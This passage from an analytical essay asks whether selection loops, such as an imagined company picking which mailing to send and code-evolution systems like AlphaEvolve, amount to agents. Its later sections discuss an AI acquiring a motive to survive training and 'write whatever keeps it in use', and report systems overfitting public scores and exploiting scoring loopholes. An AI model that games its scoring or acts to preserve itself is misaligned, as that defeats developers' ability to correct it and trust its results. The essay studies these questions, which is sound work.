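- standing intent, or commitments that outlast the moment;
- situated perception of its surroundings;
- significance appraisal, which weighs how much a situation matters;
- constrained selection among permitted behaviours;
- feedback with revision.

The paper calls this minimum "a floor, not a score", meaning that having more of one element cannot make up for lacking another. For example, mixed-initiative interaction, a line of research on assistants that decide when to interrupt their users, covers 61% of the paper's nine general elements of agency, compared with 56% for a coding agent. But a system built only on ideas from that research would not be an agent because it would lack constrained selection, while the coding agent qualifies because it has all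 five required elements.

The letter loop probably has four of the five properties, at least in part. It has a lasting instruction to maximise replies, it reads the trial counts, it chooses among the drafts it may send, and it gets feedback from the trials. Even a thermostat partly meets the feedback condition, because it senses the effect of its own switching. It is doubtful whether the letter loop has the fifth property, significance appraisal, which requires evaluations that come in degrees and draw on something the system keeps beyond the current input. A thermostat lacks this property because it only compares the temperature with a setpoint.

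Reply counts vary by degree, but the loop only compares this campaign's counts with each other and uses no stored information. A defender could answer that the counts estimate each draft's effects, and the paper lists expected consequences among the things that can enrich an evaluation. The company with a fixed scoring model has a clearer claim to appraisal, because its model is a stored estimate of how customers respond. So the company that fails the causal test with respect to replies may do better on appraisal than the one that passes, and neither verdict depends on N.

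The floor is also less sharp than it sounds. The paper classes a chatbot without memory as a non-agent and a chat assistant with memory and tools as a minimal agent. They differ by half a mark on appraisal, which raises the coverage of the general elements from 33% to 39%. Whether appraisal counts as "partial" or "absent" depends on how much the system remembers, which is a matter of degree, so the line between agent and non-agent is still vague. The paper advises scorers to flag cases close to the line between "partial" and "absent".

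Above the floor, the paper's criterion is the capacity to decide whether to act at all. The letter loop lacks this capacity because it always mails something, even if every draft did badly.

### Systems that maintain themselves

The thresholds that López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, propose come from biology. They separate four conditions:

| Condition | What the system does |
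|---|---|
| Autonomy | Regenerates the structures that keep it going, as a cell does |
| Goal-directedness | Favours states in which it can survive |
| Agency | Adjusts its dealings with the environment ahead of events, using an internal organisation that it maintains |
| Open-endedness | Changes the range of things it can sense, do and value |

A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A virus gets itself copied without being autonomous, because it depends on its host's machinery, and an ordinary machine can pursue a goal that somebody else gave it. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore reject both a single scale of agency and an all-or-nothing boundary. They start from a diagram of a cell that makes and assembles its own parts, then delete relations from it step by step. One arrangement ranks below another only if the second has every relation the first has. If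 each has a relation the other lacks, neither ranks higher.

The letter loop meets none of the four conditions. The paper proposes measuring what share of its "interpreters", the parts that turn signals into actions, a system produces or maintains itself. Engineers supplied the letter company's counting program and selector, so the loop scores zero at any N. The paper also proposes measuring how well sensing predicts later action and action predicts later sensing. A loop that runs trials could score well on this second measure, but López-Díaz and Gershenson warn that engineered controllers can too.

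They also argue that selection can operate long before any agents exist. It needs only variation, differences in how long patterns persist, and some way for the patterns to be rebuilt. One of their examples is a population of synthetic polymer vesicles, tiny compartments that grow and, unlike the letters, reproduce. They don't regard the vesicles as agents, because there is no evidence that they anticipate anything.

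López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that a system must maintain itself to have a goal, because otherwise "agent" covers anything with a preferred state, and we lose the distinction between norms a system generates and norms a designer or observer assigns to it. That is a good reason to have a word for self-maintaining systems. But the letter company's customers receive the same alarming letters wherever the goal came from, so it is a weaker reason to ignore systems that don't maintain themselves.

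### Rules that change

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* sorts systems by what they do to the information they receive. In Class I, the output follows the input so directly that, apart from noise, an observer could work out the input from the output. A Class II system transforms its input irreversibly and may have a memory, but its rule stays fixed. In Class III, the rule itself changes in response to the system's past outputs:

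next rule = G(current rule, current output)

where G is the way the system updates itself. Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

The letter loop takes in N reply counts and outputs one letter. Nobody can recover the counts from the letter, so the transformation is irreversible when N is two or more. But the loop's rule, "keep the draft with the top count", never changes, so it would always pick the same draft given the same counts. This puts the loop in Class II at any N, at least in a model that treats the trials as its input. A company that tested two drafts with a scoring model, and regularly refitted the model on replies to its own letters, would be in Class III.

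The paper illustrates the classes with simulations of three devices: a thermostatic switch, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltage) and a memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity and offset. On a plot of output against input, the switch kept to two fixed lines and the ordinary memristor retraced the same loop. The self-adjusting memristor traced a loop that drifted over time, which put it in Class III. So a single circuit element can meet a requirement that a selection loop with 1,000 drafts does not. The requirement is necessary but not sufficient, and it has little to do with success at a goal, because the update G need not aim at anything outside the device.

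### States that can stand for beliefs

Another possible requirement is that a system's internal states make sense as beliefs. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, give an exact version. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the decider cannot see everything that matters. An interpretation pairs each internal state of a machine with a probability distribution over the hidden facts. It is consistent if two conditions hold:

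1. When an input arrives, the machine moves to a state that stands for the belief Bayes' rule would produce.
2. The machine's output is always the best action given that belief and the problem's rewards.

In the worked example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability of one of two hidden possibilities. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and the other when it is higher.

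The beliefs must be consistent but need not be true, so the requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. In the letter example, let the hidden facts be how many replies each draft would draw. After noise-free trials, the loop's state represents certainty about these facts, and sending the top draft is the best action. The loop meets the requirement at both N = 2 and N = 1,000, provided a fixed rule settles ties. Because it does not retain each campaign's results, its implied model of the world must be one in which past campaigns give no information about the next. That model is false if tastes last for years, but Biehl and Virgo allow false models.

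The frozen program that writes only alarming letters passes as well, as a machine with an unshakeable belief that alarm works. In fact, every machine without randomness passes under some interpretation. Let the hidden state be a copy of the machine's own state, and let the reward go to whatever the machine does in that state. Its beliefs are then always right and its actions always optimal. (This construction is not from the paper.)

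Biehl and Virgo apply the word "agent" to a system paired with a POMDP, so the same system paired with a different decision problem is a different agent. They offer their definition as only one notion of agency and do not claim that all agents have beliefs. Using the definition as a threshold would require specifying which decision problems are allowed, much as MEG restricts the goals that an observer may propose.

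### Retesting as a substitute for a causal model

MacDermott and colleagues announced that a system must have a causal model to adapt, which seems to make an internal model unavoidable. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt published this result as a theorem in 2024. It applies to a system that performs nearly optimally across a large range of altered environments, where no single policy is best in all of them. Apart from rare special cases, anyone who knows how the system would act in each environment can reconstruct an approximate model of the causes that matter to its goal. The reconstruction is exact if the system always acts optimally.

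The reconstruction relies on the points where the system switches between actions. Suppose one group of customers replies six percentage points more often to alarming letters than to plain ones, and a second group replies three points more often to plain ones. An experimenter gradually increases the second group's share of the customers. A loop with many drafts switches to plain letters when that share passes two thirds, because one third of six equals two thirds of three. The experimenter can tell from the switching point alone that the first group's preference is twice as strong as the second's.

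So the mathematics seems to apply to the loop, and to apply better with more selection. The loop falls short of always sending the better letter by a quarter of the difference in replies between the two letters at N = 2, and by less than a thousandth of it at N = 10. Its behaviour therefore reveals the causes more precisely as N grows.

But the loop itself contains no such model. It doesn't store either group's preference, and finds out which letter wins each time by mailing letters. A system with a causal model could predict, before any trials, which letter would win if the second group made up 70% of customers, but the loop could not, whatever the value of N. The model is in the record of the loop's responses, which depends on the customers. The claim that robust agents must have learned a causal model fits systems that must act on a description of a change without first experimenting.

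Without a model, the company must retest by mailing all N drafts to real people every time tastes change. A draft that falsely threatens prosecution therefore reaches its trial group even if the loop then rejects it.

### Whether pressure can cross a structural line

For the requirements that concern a system's parts or organisation, the letter loop gets the same verdict with two drafts as with 1,000:

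| Requirement | 2 drafts | 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| All five elements, including appraisal | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Self-maintained organisation that anticipates events | No | No |
| Rule that changes with past outputs | No | No |
| States that can stand for beliefs | Yes, on a suitable reading | Yes, on a suitable reading |
| Internal causal model | No | No |

If a threshold concerns structure, and raising N doesn't change the structure, then no amount of selection pressure can make a system cross it. This inference holds for the letter loop when there are at least two drafts.

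It does not hold for the step from one draft to two, which lets customers' replies affect the choice of letter. That change in structure changes the result of the causal test, no matter how rarely the company compares its drafts.

A more serious limit is that the inference covers the loop but not what it selects. Suppose the company tests whole mailing programs instead of letters, and one candidate in 10,000 remembers past campaigns, models its customers and plans ahead. If that program draws the most replies, the company will rarely pick it at N = 100 but probably will at N = 10,000. The loop is still the same sort of system, but the company has probably put an agent in charge of its mail. Proof that the loop could never become an agent would have falsely reassured the company.

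Organisms are also products of selection, yet they meet the requirements that the letter loop fails. Natural selection could build structures that meet them because each generation inherited from the survivors of the last. The inference therefore holds only if the generator stays the same, which is true of the letter company as described but not of every selection loop. López-Díaz and Gershenson add that selection can shape the precursors of agency without any general tendency to progress towards it.

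### A threshold in the amount of information

Some thresholds are values of a quantity, and sometimes that value can be calculated. *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) calculates one for a simulated forager. The forager moves across a plane at constant speed, burns fuel at a fixed rate and dies when the fuel runs out. When it detects food within a distance R, it heads straight for it, collecting anything that comes within a shorter distance r.

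The researchers added random error to the forager's sense of direction and calculated how much information it got from each detection. A completely random heading carries 0 bits, and halving the range of error adds one bit. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels, starting each forager with half a tank of fuel.

As the information decreased, the average lifetime at first hardly changed, then fell steeply. The place where it starts to fall follows from geometry. A forager can still collect food at the edge of its range if its heading is wrong by no more than the angle whose sine is r/R. To be sure of staying within that angle, it needs

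information = log₂(π / arcsin(r/R)) bits

This is about 2.6 bits if r is half of R, and 5.0 bits if r is a tenth of R. The formula does not include speed or fuel consumption, and the curve of simulated lifetimes bent where predicted at six different speeds and with four different search methods.

The same geometry explains the steepness. Below the threshold, each lost bit halves the chance of reaching food first detected at the edge of the range. The change is still continuous, and Sowinski and colleagues place the threshold where an extra bit extends lifetime most. In a rich enough environment, the threshold hardly matters because a fast enough forager can live almost indefinitely on food it runs into, with no sense of direction.

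Sowinski and colleagues suggest that such thresholds may help to explain how systems become autonomous agents, but they leave this to future work. Their simulation does not show a system becoming an agent, because the forager follows the same procedure at every noise level below complete randomness. The threshold separates the noise levels at which that procedure keeps the forager alive from those at which it does not. It is therefore more like a physical limit, such as the load at which a roof collapses, than like the boundary of a vague word such as "heap".

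A letter company would have a similar steep stretch if its survival depended on its letters. Suppose it runs one campaign a month, a single plain mailing would ruin it, and other misfortunes would ruin it in 1% of months. Its expected life is about 4 months at N = 2, 56 months at N = 7 and 91 months at N = 10, and it can never exceed 100 months. The seventh draft adds the most expected life because the risk from a plain letter then falls to roughly the level of the other risks. If the other misfortunes became rarer, the steep stretch would move to a higher N, even with the same loop.

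## Feeding selected outputs back into the generator

Raising N never improves the letter company's drafts, because no selected draft influences the next batch. If selected drafts did, each round of selection could start where the last one stopped. This process, called cumulative selection, is the most promising candidate for a change in kind because it alters the generator. The calculations about digits and letters below do not come from the works discussed.

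### Twenty digits

Suppose a loop has to find one particular string of 20 binary digits. There are 2^20 such strings, so drawing them blindly takes 1,048,576 attempts on average. Now suppose the loop stores its best string so far, changes one random digit in each trial, and keeps the change if more digits match the target. With k digits wrong, the chance of picking one of them is k/20, so the next improvement takes 20/k trials on average. From a start with ten digits wrong, the total is

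20/10 + 20/9 + ... + 20/1 ≈ 59 trials

Choosing the best of 59 blind draws can shift the output distribution by at most 3.1 nats of KL divergence. With about the same number of trials, the loop that changes one digit at a time always ends on the same string, which is a shift of 13.9 nats.

Feeding selected outputs back into the generator works only if the score gives partial credit. If the target scores 1 and every other string scores 0, no single change to a string with ten wrong digits raises the score, so a loop that keeps only improvements never changes the string. A loop that also accepts ties moves between strings at random and needs about 1.1 million trials, slightly more than blind drawing, because it keeps returning to strings it has already tried.

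Partial credit comes in degrees. Suppose the digits form equal blocks and the score counts only the blocks that are completely right. In each trial the loop redraws one random block, and it keeps the result if the score rises. Starting with every block wrong, it needs:

| Digits in each block | Average number of trials |
|---|---|
| 5 | 267 |
| 10 | 3,072 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |

With a single block of 20, the loop is back to drawing blindly.

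### Winners in the next prompt

One way to feed selected outputs back is to show them to the generator. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that does this with computer programs. A user supplies a starting program and code that scores programs. At each step, the system puts earlier programs from a database into a prompt with their scores and asks a language model for changes. It then runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the database. The database favours high-scoring programs but keeps some variety so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

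Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the method known since 1969 needs 49. To check whether the feedback mattered, they ran a version that showed the language model the same initial program every time. This version did clearly worse on both tasks they tried.

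Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it excelled when it could improve a smooth score step by step and sometimes struggled otherwise. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. The researchers could have scored arrangements by counting the touching cylinders, but a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster, presumably because it gives partial credit for a near miss. The system also exploited loopholes, for example when the scoring code checked a condition only at separate points instead of everywhere.

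The method has since spread. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year, lists quantum circuits with a tenth of the previous error and a 30% cut in errors when detecting genetic variants. In July, Beyer (2026) announced that the system was available to all Google Cloud customers. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) builds on OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation, to search for matrices that contain as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns.

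According to Google DeepMind (2026), a related system, Aletheia, has a verifier that sends solutions needing minor fixes to a reviser, and the system can report that it has failed to solve a problem. The letter loop can't send an output for revision or report failure.

Feeding selected outputs back through the prompt lets the generator build on earlier results. A language model might almost never write a certain program from scratch, yet be quite likely to produce it by editing a program it has just read. The ceiling on best-of-N depends on how rare the best output is, so it rises as the prompts improve. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so whether the generator has changed depends on whether one counts the prompt as part of it.

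### How much the feedback contributes

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of reusing earlier programs from the effect of training the model on its attempts. The task was to write fast code for a matrix operation on a graphics chip, and each version of the system made 25,600 attempts. The table gives the running time of each version's best program in microseconds.

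| | No training | Training on attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt starts from scratch | 5,352 | 5,274 |
| Attempts start from earlier programs | 2,061 | 1,203 |

The top left entry is ordinary best-of-N. Reuse alone cut the time by more than 60%, while training alone cut it by less than 2%. Training helped a lot once the model could build on earlier programs, and only the combination beat the best human entry, which took 1,371 microseconds.

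Feeding selected outputs back into the generator does not always give better results than selecting once. On a number theory problem posed by Paul Erdős, choosing the best of 25,600 attempts produced a better bound than OpenEvolve did with the same model and the same number of attempts. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenEvolve's long prompts caused many of its responses to be cut short. The single round of selection also produced a better bound than the original AlphaEvolve had found.

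*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares code evolution with two baselines. One samples programs independently. The other shows the model a random subset of the earlier programs that ran successfully, without favouring high scorers. This second baseline has memory but hardly any selection, so some of the benefit people attribute to evolution may come from memory.

The histories of individual runs also make cumulative selection look less dramatic. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each, across four such systems. The winning program was typically only six steps from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests. About 30% of the lines of code the systems added exactly copied lines they had deleted earlier. On mathematical tasks, adjusting the numerical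 settings of a single program from the middle of a run matched or beat the run's final score in 13 of 15 cases. Much of the late progress was therefore fine-tuning that a conventional method could have done.

Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 prompts that had each produced a new best score during a run and gave each one to a model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically achieved 76% of the original's score. So the gains seem to come largely from the accumulated prompt and less from a lucky draw, whereas best-of-N improves only through lucky draws.

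### Training the generator on winners

The other way to feed winners back is to train the generator to produce more outputs like them. Suppose the letter company tests two drafts at a time and, after each round, retrains its program so that alarming letters are exactly as common among its drafts as they were among the winners. After one round, 75% of single drafts are alarming, after two 93.8%, and after three 99.6%. In general, a single draft after r rounds is as likely to be alarming as the best of 2^r drafts from the original program. After three rounds, the company can stop selecting, and alarming letters will be as common in its mailings as they were at N = 8.

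N can therefore be a misleading measure of selection pressure. If a company writes only one draft and sends it, with no trials and no selector, that draft may still be the result of a great deal of earlier selection.

If the company stops training, its program is a frozen policy and generally fails the causal test. Even if the company keeps testing two drafts, the loop is less responsive than it was before training. A reversal in customers' taste used to lower the share of alarming mailings by 50 percentage points. After three rounds of training, it lowers the share by only 0.8 points, because the selector rarely has a plain letter to choose. If the company keeps training on the new winners, it takes eight rounds to undo the first three and make most drafts plain. If the program no longer writes any plain letters, selection cannot bring them back.

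Training can also have the opposite effect and make a generator adapt better. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, trained small language models inside a loop like AlphaEvolve's, rewarding them for the scores of the programs they produced by editing earlier ones. (They had to penalise copies of earlier programs to stop a model from returning the best one unchanged.) When run in the loop without further training, the trained models made faster progress and reached better final scores than the original models, including on problems they had not trained on. Training in a static environment did not produce the same improvement.

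The models had apparently learned something about how to improve a program, as well as what a good program looks like. Their policy adapts within a single run, using the programs in the prompt, although their weights no longer change. A letter program with this skill could read last month's reply counts and adjust its letters accordingly. If responding to the counts is a change of policy, the program could pass the causal test at N = 1.

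### Turning the feedback up gradually

Under some structural conditions for agency, feeding winners back matters in a way that raising N never does. If a loop retrains on its winners, its rule changes with its past outputs, unlike the letter loop's rule. If a loop keeps a database, its history affects what it does next. A defender of thresholds can therefore argue that the loop becomes a different kind of system when the first winner is fed back.

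But both kinds of feedback can begin at very low levels. In the 20-digit example, the loop could alter its stored string in a fraction f of trials and draw blindly in the rest, with a blind draw counting only if it matches the target.

| Share of trials that build on the stored string | Average number of trials |
|---|---|
| None | 1,048,576 |
| 1% | about 5,900 |
| 10% | about 590 |
| All | 59 |

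The result changes continuously along this scale, although the first 1% makes by far the largest difference. The strength of retraining can also be varied continuously. If only a tenth of the retrained program's drafts follow the winners' frequencies and the rest follow the old program's, one round raises the share of alarming drafts from 50% to 52.5%, and reaching 99.6% takes about 54 rounds instead of three.

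Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a dial of another sort, which sets how strongly training favours the best attempts. Their objective is

log of the average of exp(β × reward)

Raising β shifts training from improving the average attempt toward rewarding only the very best attempts. β was adjusted during training because a high value made the early stages unstable, while a low value stopped rewarding small improvements later on.

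So the dispute resembles the earlier one about a company that compares its drafts in only one campaign in a million. The structure changes as soon as f is above zero, but the behaviour changes gradually. The case for a change in kind is still stronger here than for the step from one draft to two, because feedback changes what further effort can achieve. Each extra digit in the target doubles the number of trials needed without feedback, but adds only a few when there is feedback and partial credit.

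### When selection produces predictors

A selection loop may select something that predicts, even if the loop itself does not. The essay *Optimisation* distinguishes things that selection has shaped to achieve an outcome, such as antibiotic-resistant bacteria, from things that predict how to achieve it, such as a hacker breaking into a system. Predictors tend to cope with new situations, while things shaped only by selection often fail outside the conditions that shaped them. A commenter on the essay suggests that when an environment is complicated and varies from place to place, the easiest solution for a selective process is to produce a predictor that handles the local details. The commenter's examples include mammals with brains.

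Suppose the letter company selects among whole mailing programs and has k groups of customers, each of which prefers either plain or alarming letters. Most candidate programs are fixed lists that assign a random tone to each group, so one list in 2^k is right about every group. One candidate in 10,000 is instead a predictor, which works out each group's preference from past replies. Perfect lists are slightly more common than predictors when there are 13 groups, but less common when there are 14. With 30 groups, a program with a perfect score is almost certainly a predictor.

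That calculation assumes a single round of selection. Cumulative selection weakens the argument because it can correct a list one entry at a time. A list for 20 groups is a string of 20 digits, and 59 trials will fix it if half the entries start out wrong. But a list for a million groups would take about 14 million trials, and no list helps with a group that first appears after selection has ended. Predictors therefore have the advantage when situations are very numerous, new or changing, but complexity alone does not give them that advantage.

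Some evidence comes from machines. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran their system on a past programming contest in which players choose between producing more now and investing in future capacity. The winning program drew up several plans, searched for improvements to them, and estimated how much future production each upgrade would bring. It outscored every human entrant and did much better than the best of 25,600 independent attempts. AlphaEvolve goes further in what Georgiev and colleagues call its search mode, where each candidate is a program that searches for a mathematical object within a time limit. The candidate's score is that of the best object it finds.

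Neither case shows planning arising where nobody wanted it. The contest practically asks for a planner, the language model had probably read about such methods, and researchers designed the search mode to select searchers. What the examples do show is that selection will keep and refine a planner if the generator can supply one and the score rewards planning. (Sceptics can reply that the generator did the creating and selection only did the rejecting.)

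### What training selects for

The behavioural selection model applies similar reasoning to an AI's motives. It treats an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence during training to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen the pattern. A motive, in this model, is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will bring about some result.

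Very different motives can do equally well. Suppose the company trains a capable drafting program on winners while customers prefer alarming letters. The program might end up with any of these:

- a habit of writing alarming letters, with no interest in their effects;
- a desire for replies, or for whatever else makes training strengthen it;
- a desire for something that comes later, such as influence over next year's mailings, for which it must first survive training.

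All three produce the same letters during training, so selection on behaviour cannot distinguish between them. According to the model, which one develops depends on other factors, such as how simple each pattern is, how quickly it works, and how common it was before training. The letters differ only when conditions change. If the program learns that taste has reversed, the habit still produces alarming letters, while the desire for replies produces plain ones. The third program might write whatever keeps it in use.

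A flawed score puts the developers' intended motive at a disadvantage. A motive to write honest reminders will lose to a motive to get replies whenever dishonest letters draw more replies. The intended motive may still survive, because training is limited and can only strengthen behaviour that the generator sometimes produces. If the model never happens to cheat during training, cheating is never rewarded.

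Some of the model's premises have experimental support. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had improved on a contest's public score and tested them on hidden cases. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, so selection had favoured features that raised the public score without improving performance on the real task. Wang and colleagues saw improvement on untrained problems, which is consistent with the idea that general patterns can prevail over narrow ones. But the improvement was in a general skill at improving programs, which a model can have without wanting anything.

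How well the word "selection" fits this kind of training is also debatable. Most language models learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to the weights in whatever direction improves the score. One commenter on *Optimisation* objects that this involves no pool of candidates and no rejection. Another replies that each adjustment in effect picks one of many possible small steps. For the behavioural selection model, the word matters less than whether behaviour that scores well strengthens the patterns that produced it, which tends to happen under gradient descent.

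## The objection that filtering is never the pursuit of a goal

Many selection loops, including the letter company's, never feed the options they select back into the loop, so a sceptic can dismiss them as mere filters. Four arguments support this objection: a filter only removes things, selecting is different from steering, the goal belongs to whoever wrote the score, and nothing inside the loop represents a goal. These arguments come from a debate that is mostly about organisms and natural selection and does not include the applications to letters or their arithmetic.

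### A filter only removes

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any particular child can, since each child learned elsewhere and would still be able to read if the school had turned them away. Sober thought natural selection had the same limit. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, states the claim precisely: selection cannot explain why an individual has its traits, as opposed to that same individual having other traits. Helgeson defends Sober against a prominent critic, Bence Nanay, who in Helgeson's view did not address this claim.

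The drafts in the letter example fit Sober's account, because selection affects only whether the company sends a draft. The third draft of a campaign, for example, has a 50% chance of being alarming, whatever customers like and however many other drafts the company tests.

The philosopher Karen Neander replied that selection helps to create traits when it is cumulative, because what survives one round affects what can arise in the next. Sober agreed that adaptations arise in this way. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) favours Neander's side, for the same reason that the 20-digit search went so much faster when it could build on its progress. Without cumulative selection, even a billion people making a billion random guesses each could expect to match a given sequence only if it were no longer than about 12 letters.

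Almost none of Neander's reply applies to a single round of selection. Neander set aside the case of a "progressive sieve", a tube with finer and finer meshes through which someone pours gravel. The sieve only resembles cumulative selection because, as Arthur points out, the last mesh alone would have given the same result. Similarly, a letter company that made its drafts pass a 5% reply rate, then 6%, then 7%, would keep the same drafts if it applied only the 7% test. Cumulative selection also requires that random changes don't destroy earlier gains too quickly. Above a critical rate of loss, which Arthur calls the error threshold, the search becomes effectively random. The letter company is far above this threshold, because it throws everything away after each campaign and starts with new drafts.

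The sceptic can't show that filtering is never the pursuit of a goal just by pointing out that a filter only rejects options it didn't make. Suppose a loop drafts two kinds of letter in equal numbers and selects which to send according to customers' taste. If that taste reverses, the mix of letters sent reverses too, even though the mix of drafts stays the same, so selection explains which kind of letter the loop sends. Similarly, a diner who orders soup didn't cook it or write the menu, and only passed over the other dishes, but may well have been trying to get soup.

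The classroom also differs from the letter trials in what it filters on. Admission doesn't make a child literate. Similarly, the telephone survey reaches too many pensioners, but calling people in the afternoon doesn't make them stay at home. The trials filter on replies, which are an effect of the letters, and sending the winning letter to everyone produces that effect again on a larger scale. MacDermott and colleagues say of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn because water makes the grass green, that "the consequences drive the behaviour". In the letter loop, too, the letters' effects determine which one is sent. The argument that a filter only removes is therefore a good reason to deny goals to a filter on existing properties, but a weak one when the filter scores outcomes.

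### Selecting is not steering

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of process that people call optimisation. A selection process compares options that it can try out. It gets feedback on each one, trying one doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final choice matters. A control process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has a single flight, during which it must use partial feedback to correct its course, and each correction affects what it can do next. *Feedback is central to agency* makes a related distinction between two self-driving cars. One has every turn programmed in advance, which works only if nothing unexpected is on the road. The other adjusts to what its sensors detect.

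A sceptic can say that only control counts as pursuing a goal. Control and selection also have to be measured differently. For a selection process, one can compare the chosen option with a random one, as KL divergence and the win rate do. A control system such as a guided missile takes only one path, so judging how well it steers requires assumptions about what else might have happened.

Demski admits that the line between selection and control is blurred. A chess program is a controller during a game, where every move counts, but it finds its moves by searching through many. An efficient search also has to control its own trials, because each one uses resources and it must decide what to try next. Demski classes the "multi-armed bandit", the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines whose odds never change, as control because the gambler really wins or loses at every pull, although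 the fixed options make it look like selection.

Demski treats natural selection as selection, but one commenter on the essay thinks it fits the description poorly, because it can only modify what already exists and because how good a variant is depends on which other variants have survived. Another commenter points out that some optimisers neither compare options nor steer, such as a program that finds the lowest point of a simple curve by solving an equation.

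The letter loop is like a selection process in that it can try any draft it has and gets a count for each. Trying one draft changes how good the others are only if the trials tire customers out. But the trials matter as well as the final choice, because they reach real people. Suppose the company has 100,000 customers, tests each draft on 100 of them and sends nobody two letters.

| Drafts tested | Customers used in trials | Share of all customers who get an alarming letter |
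|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 75% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 99.4% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 95% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 50% |

Ten is the best fixed number of drafts. Beyond that, extra trials use up more customers than the better choice of letter justifies, and with 1,000 drafts nobody is left to receive the winner. A company can do better by testing drafts one at a time and stopping once it has tried both kinds. It then needs three drafts on average, and 99.85% of customers get an alarming letter. This company is in the gambler's position and has begun to steer, though its stopping rule relies on knowing that there are only two kinds of letter.

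A loop that tests in the real world is a selector within one campaign, but over several it behaves like a simple controller, even with a fixed N. If taste reverses, the counts change and so does the next mailing, much as a thermostat responds to a reading. The company with a fixed scoring model is more like the car with programmed turns.

This fits a suggestion in *Selection vs Control* that "selection" and "control" may describe two kinds of analysis more than two kinds of object. A commenter who had helped write the paper that prompted the essay agreed, and argued that selectors may pursue goals more reliably than controllers. In a very unfamiliar situation, a selector will still pick an option that scores well, while a controller may stop working. The commenter had little confidence in this argument, and it holds only if the scoring still works in that situation. Even so, selection can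 differ from control and be no less a way of pursuing a goal.

### The goal belongs to someone else

The letter company's managers chose to count replies, and the selector would have maximised complaints if they had counted those instead. A sceptic can conclude that the managers have a goal and the loop is their tool.

*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* makes a similar argument about living things. On the usual view, according to the paper, an organism is an agent if it can direct its behaviour towards goals. The paper objects that if natural selection shaped this behaviour, the organism no more causes it than a robot lawnmower causes its own mowing. One can write an organism's behaviour B as a function of everything it senses, Γ:

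B = f(Γ)

The important question, then, is what explains f. If natural selection has fixed a response to each kind of stimulus, it has already determined what the organism will do.

The paper proposes that agents deliberate. A deliberating organism weighs several goals when the ones it inherited don't settle what to do, and then decides for itself. The letter loop has no such freedom, because its rule, "send the draft with the top count", settles almost everything. Adding a count of complaints wouldn't help, since somebody would have to decide in advance how many replies a complaint is worth. The rule does leave ties open, and with 1,000 drafts about 500 usually share first place, but choosing among them by coin toss isn't weighing goals.

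Part of the paper's case against pre-decision is weak. It argues that when an organism has only partial information about its surroundings, there may be no set of commands that completely determines its behaviour, and it cites a proof that such decision problems are undecidable. That proof shows that no single program can find the best plan for every such problem. A fixed program can still solve a particular one, as Biehl and Virgo's machine does by tracking a single number.

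#### Whether agency explains anything

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, want biologists to stop explaining organisms' behaviour by their agency. They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness: adaptation, which natural selection explains, and a cognitive kind found only in some animals with complex nervous systems. They argue that, beyond these, yeast, ferns and mammals share nothing that needs the name "agency". For example, some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets and panes of glass, apparently mistaking them for water. They seem to pursue a goal that harms their offspring because selection shaped their response to shiny surfaces when such surfaces were nearly always water. A frozen program that keeps writing alarming letters after customers' taste has reversed is much like these insects.

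They also object that behaviour fits too many goals. If a stem cell dies without turning into a specialised cell, we can't tell from its behaviour whether it failed at one goal or achieved another. This objection has less force against the letter loop, because somebody wrote down its score. But their main point still applies to the loop, because an engineer who knows the selection rule and the customers' taste can calculate the chance of every kind of mailing without calling anything an agent.

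Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, give a practical answer. Explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and take less computation than step-by-step ones, and they can suggest hypotheses about how something works, but they may leave things out. "It wants replies" is useful to someone who has never seen the company's code, but it leaves out that the loop tries drafts at random. Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, complains that DiFrisco and Gawne chose a broad target, though he agrees that anyone who says natural selection can't explain agency needs strong proof.

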